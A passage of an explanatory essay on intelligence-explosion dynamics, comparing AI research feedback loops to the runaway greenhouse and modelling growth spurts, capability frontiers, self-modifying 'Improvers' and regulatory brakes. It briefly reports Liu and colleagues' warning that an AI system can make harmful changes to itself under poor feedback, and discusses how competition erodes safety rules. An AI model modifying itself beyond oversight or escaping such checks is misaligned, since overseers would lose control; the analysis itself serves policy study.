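Published values for the limit range from 280 to 310 watts per square metre for a planet of the Earth's mass, according to *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026). A detailed calculation by Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, gave 282. The Earth now absorbs about 239, so it is below the limit.

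Dessler uses this gap to estimate roughly how much carbon dioxide a runaway would need. The gap is at least 40 watts and each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4, so it would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the pre-industrial concentration. Dessler doubts there is anywhere near enough fossil fuel for that. The Sun is a more likely cause, because it brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years and could push the Earth over the limit in one or two billion years.

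The margin may be smaller than this estimate suggests. Goldblatt and colleagues found that greenhouse gases also reduce this margin, which is the amount by which outgoing heat can exceed absorbed sunlight as the planet warms. It was 24 watts with pre-industrial gases, 18 in a high-emission scenario for 2100 and 8 in a more extreme one. It disappeared when carbon dioxide was 30,000 parts per million, about a hundred times the pre-industrial level. They also found that a cloudless atmosphere of steam would absorb up to 294 watts of sunlight, more than the limit on outgoing heat, so a steam-covered Earth could stay hot under today's Sun.

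Even so, they do not expect foreseeable emissions to cause a runaway. Around 50 million years ago, when the Sun was only about 1 per cent dimmer than today, the air held a few thousand parts per million of carbon dioxide and the Earth was about 10 °C warmer, yet the oceans remained. Goldblatt and Watson likewise consider a human-caused runaway unlikely even in principle, but do not rule it out completely, because scientists poorly understand how clouds behave in hot, steamy air.

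In the ice and steam cases, f changes a great deal, but the geometry of the planet and the physics of radiation and evaporation determine how. Scientists can therefore estimate f for climates that nobody has observed. AI research has no comparable laws for predicting how f will change.

### Drift, choices and new loops

Some feedback terms in AI research change as capability rises. For example, if AI-written code contains fewer errors, more of it survives testing and reaches the next AI model. In Burtsev's model, this raises χ, the share of AI's potential benefit that carries over to a successor. Burtsev also notes that human review or experimental capacity may become a bottleneck as AI produces more work, which would lower χ and weaken the loop.

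Other terms depend on what a laboratory chooses to automate. Automating the task that holds up all its other work will raise κ more than automating a task people already did quickly. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI's contribution as given, but suggest that future models should include this choice.

AI systems can make such choices too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "Improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to an AI agent. In most existing methods, the agent changes while the Improver stays the same. Liu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems in which the Improver itself changes. They stress that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. A rewritten Improver could therefore raise κ, lower it or leave it unchanged.

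A discovery can also create a feedback loop that nobody had listed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is good only at narrow optimisation but finds an algorithm for learning efficiently during use. A model with that algorithm could improve from each day's work without waiting for another training run. Researchers could not infer the strength of this new loop from estimates of the older ones.

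Researchers can track drift by repeating their measurements. To predict laboratories' choices, they also need to know what the laboratories want and can afford. Past data may contain no sign of a new feedback loop before it appears.

### Growth spurts

Drift can turn a runaway into ordinary growth. Cunningham and colleagues show this with their example of two training processes, or sub-algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. The compute costs of the two add up:

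1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ is the efficiency of the sub-algorithm that AI cannot improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the one it can. A 1 per cent increase in A₂ raises overall efficiency by 1 per cent times the second sub-algorithm's share of the compute. That share shrinks as A₂ rises, so each further 1 per cent increase raises overall efficiency by less.

Suppose the second sub-algorithm uses 90 per cent of the compute at first. Let β be 0.5, and let each 1 per cent gain in overall efficiency speed up AI's work on this sub-algorithm by 1 per cent. The feedback factor is then the sub-algorithm's share of the compute divided by 0.5. The last column compares the growth rate of overall efficiency with the rate at the start.

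| Gain in A₂ | Share of compute | Overall efficiency | f | Overall growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 per cent | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 3-fold | 75 per cent | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| 9-fold | 50 per cent | 5 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 30-fold | 23 per cent | 7.7 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 100-fold | 8 per cent | 9.2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Overall growth starts to slow after a threefold gain in A₂, when f is still 1.5. The loop keeps speeding up work on the second sub-algorithm until f falls to 1, but each further gain there raises overall efficiency by less. Overall efficiency cannot rise more than tenfold, because the first sub-algorithm still needs its original tenth of the compute.

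Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Someone who measured f at the start would correctly find a runaway but could not tell how soon it would end. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches the limit of how far it can be improved. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. A spurt can restart if AI learns to improve whatever is holding progress back.

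They expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes more compute, so architecture research may become the bottleneck.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the **narrow capability** that AI needs to improve algorithms from the **broad capability** that makes it useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop runs only through narrow capability. AI research could therefore accelerate while growth in AI's usefulness elsewhere stayed steady or even slowed.

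Whether broad capability accelerates as well depends on how much of each gain in efficiency it receives, and on whether that amount is changing. The condition adds one term to the earlier one for algorithms:

total elasticity + superelasticity > 1

The superelasticity is the percentage change in the effect of A on broad capability when A rises by 1 per cent. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also makes later gains 0.3 per cent less useful for broad capability, the superelasticity is −0.3 and the two sum to 0.9. Broad capability then grows ever more slowly, even though algorithms keep improving faster.

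This could happen if computing power were enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while other skills depended on scarce data. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capability is the more likely of the two in the near term. They expect fast progress in areas such as mathematics and software, and slow progress in less self-contained work.

The separation may not last, because a narrow system might discover a method that also improves broad capability. For capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, their best guess is a superelasticity near zero, because scores have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. That evidence comes from scaling compute, and better algorithms might not have the same effect.

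### A frontier that gets harder to approach

Burtsev models a runaway that ends by itself. Research can raise capability only up to a frontier set by the current research paradigm, and progress gets harder without limit as capability approaches it. Meanwhile χ rises towards 1, because more of AI's work makes it into the next model.

These two changes have opposite effects on the reproduction number, Burtsev's version of f. The table gives its value in a scenario with a weak loop and in one with a loop five times as strong.

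| Progress towards the frontier | Share of AI's benefit that survives | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 20 per cent | 0.88 | 1.06 | 5.3 |
| 50 per cent | 0.99 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| 80 per cent | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 95 per cent | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The weak loop is above the threshold only between about 11 and 30 per cent of the way to the frontier. Even this short runaway has a lasting effect, because the research that follows starts from a higher level. With the weak loop, AGI arrives after 12.9 years and ASI after 24.7, compared with 24 and 96 years without AI's help. In another scenario, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but AGI still arrives 2.7 years earlier than without AI's help, and ASI 22 years earlier. These times are again illustrative.

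A new paradigm could move the frontier. Suppose the weak loop is halfway to the frontier, where its reproduction number is 0.74, and a discovery makes the frontier twice as far away. Progress immediately gets easier, and the reproduction number jumps to 2.2. Burtsev concludes that there could be several runaways, each starting with a new paradigm and ending when that paradigm's opportunities run out.

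The model assumes a frontier where difficulty rises without limit while AI's contribution stays bounded, so any runaway must end. It does not show that such a frontier exists or how close it is. Burtsev concludes only that a runaway can be temporary.

### Does self-modification defeat the method?

An AI research system that can rewrite its own Improver might seem to make any feedback sum worthless. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports this view by showing that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers make strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation.

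Whether efficiency becomes infinite by some date depends on the total time taken by an endless series of further gains. Measurements cover only part of that series, and fast growth in the unmeasured part can make up for slow growth in the rest. For example, two laboratories could both have an f of 0.6 until efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, when one discovers a new loop that raises its f to 1.3 and the other stays at 0.6. Their data would be identical until the discovery. Even steadily rising growth rates, such as Ord's example of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months, would not show that efficiency will become infinite by some date, because growth can accelerate forever while efficiency remains finite at every date.

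However, Ord's result is about growth towards infinity, which depends on the whole future path. The current sign of the net feedback depends only on present conditions, so good enough data could show what it is, but not how long it will last. Ord therefore treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it.

Self-modification also does not take a system outside mathematics. If a term changes, we can treat it as another variable and include whatever changes it. Cunningham and colleagues already do this for chips and data by combining them with algorithms in one larger system, whose dominant eigenvalue shows whether it runs away. The Improver's quality could be another variable. Suppose that these elasticities describe a laboratory:

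| | Algorithms 1 per cent better | Improver 1 per cent better |
|---|---|---|
| Work on algorithms speeds up by | 0.8 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Work on the Improver speeds up by | 0.4 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

If the Improver never changed, the total elasticity would be 0.8 and growth would slow. If both can change, improving each by 1 per cent speeds up work on each by 1.2 per cent, so growth accelerates. An analysis that held the Improver fixed would therefore wrongly predict that growth slows.

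This reply works only for changes that researchers can identify and measure. They could estimate the effect of a better Improver by having an old and a new version improve the same agent, but they cannot add a variable for a discovery nobody has made. The elasticities of the larger system can also change, so adding variables does not completely remove the problem.

The most useful addition for drift is a climate-style correction that tracks how quickly f is changing. Suppose that f is 0.56, the central estimate for research today from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, and that it rises by 0.05 (an invented rate) with each doubling of efficiency. The loop would reach the threshold after 8.8 doublings. That would take about five and a half years if efficiency tripled each year, and about two and a half if it grew twelvefold each year. If f rose twice as fast, both times would halve. Laboratories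 would therefore learn a lot from measuring f repeatedly by the same method, even if each measurement had the same unknown bias.

The sum is still useful when its terms can change. It can show whether the loop amplifies or runs away under present conditions, which term matters most, and what a particular change would do, such as doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experimental compute. It can also support a short forecast over a range in which the terms have been changing slowly.

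The gain formula is less reliable for forecasting where growth will settle, because it assumes that f stays constant until then. In the simple research model, growth takes two years or more to settle, and f could change considerably in that time. We also can't rule out a later runaway just because f is below 1 today, or predict how far a current runaway will go just because f is above 1.

### Limits that strengthen as AI improves

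Changes in the feedback terms can also make a runaway less likely. Work that AI cannot do becomes a tighter bottleneck as the rest speeds up, and algorithms can approach a limit. Ord adds that growing size or complexity might strain a system, which could stop progress long before it reaches any ideal design. Liu and colleagues warn that poor feedback can lead an AI system to make harmful changes to itself, and that errors can build up from one round to the next.

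A shortage of chips or electricity can delay the use of better AI without weakening the loop. Burtsev supposes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and that available compute grows by about 28 per cent a year. With the weak loop, software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. If available compute is twice what AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, it takes 15.6 years to grow to what ASI needs, so the shortage adds nearly four years. In this model the software keeps improving in the meantime, so the reproduction number does not change. In practice, a laboratory that could not run its best models would also be unable to use them for research.

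Rules can act as a restoring term only if they tighten as capability rises. A rule that always halves the speed of research leaves f unchanged, just as a larger budget does. Suppose β is 1, κ is 1.2, and better models must go through longer safety tests. If these tests slow research by 0.4 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the net feedback falls from +0.2 to −0.2. Adding this 0.4 to the restoring term reduces f from 1.2 to 0.86.

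Ord lists several restrictions that governments or companies could adopt, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. These are all proposals, as are the legal waiting period that Amodei suggests, the cap on research compute and the freeze. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, but it is voluntary and the same length for every model it covers, so it does not get longer as capability rises.

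Public opposition already slows the growth of compute, an outside input, somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Opposition would become a restoring term if it grew as AI became more capable, which is plausible, but no one has measured how strong that effect would be.

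Competition could weaken any of these limits. Burtsev notes that it can lead laboratories to delegate more of their research to AI and to develop successors sooner. Competition also means that a rule at one laboratory may not be enough. In the earlier example of three laboratories, each had a reproduction number of 0.6 and the group's total was 1.1. If one laboratory halves its own number, the total falls only to 1.02, and the runaway continues. If all three do, the total falls to 0.8 and the runaway stops.

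A laboratory that acts alone also falls behind, and a rule that tightens with capability sets it back more over time. Its rivals gain most from ignoring such a rule when their own feedback loops are strong, which is also when the rule matters most. A shared rule would reduce this pressure if each laboratory could check that the others were following it. They would also need to agree on when a model was capable enough for the rule to tighten, and Ord cautions that current measures of AI capability are rough and noisy.
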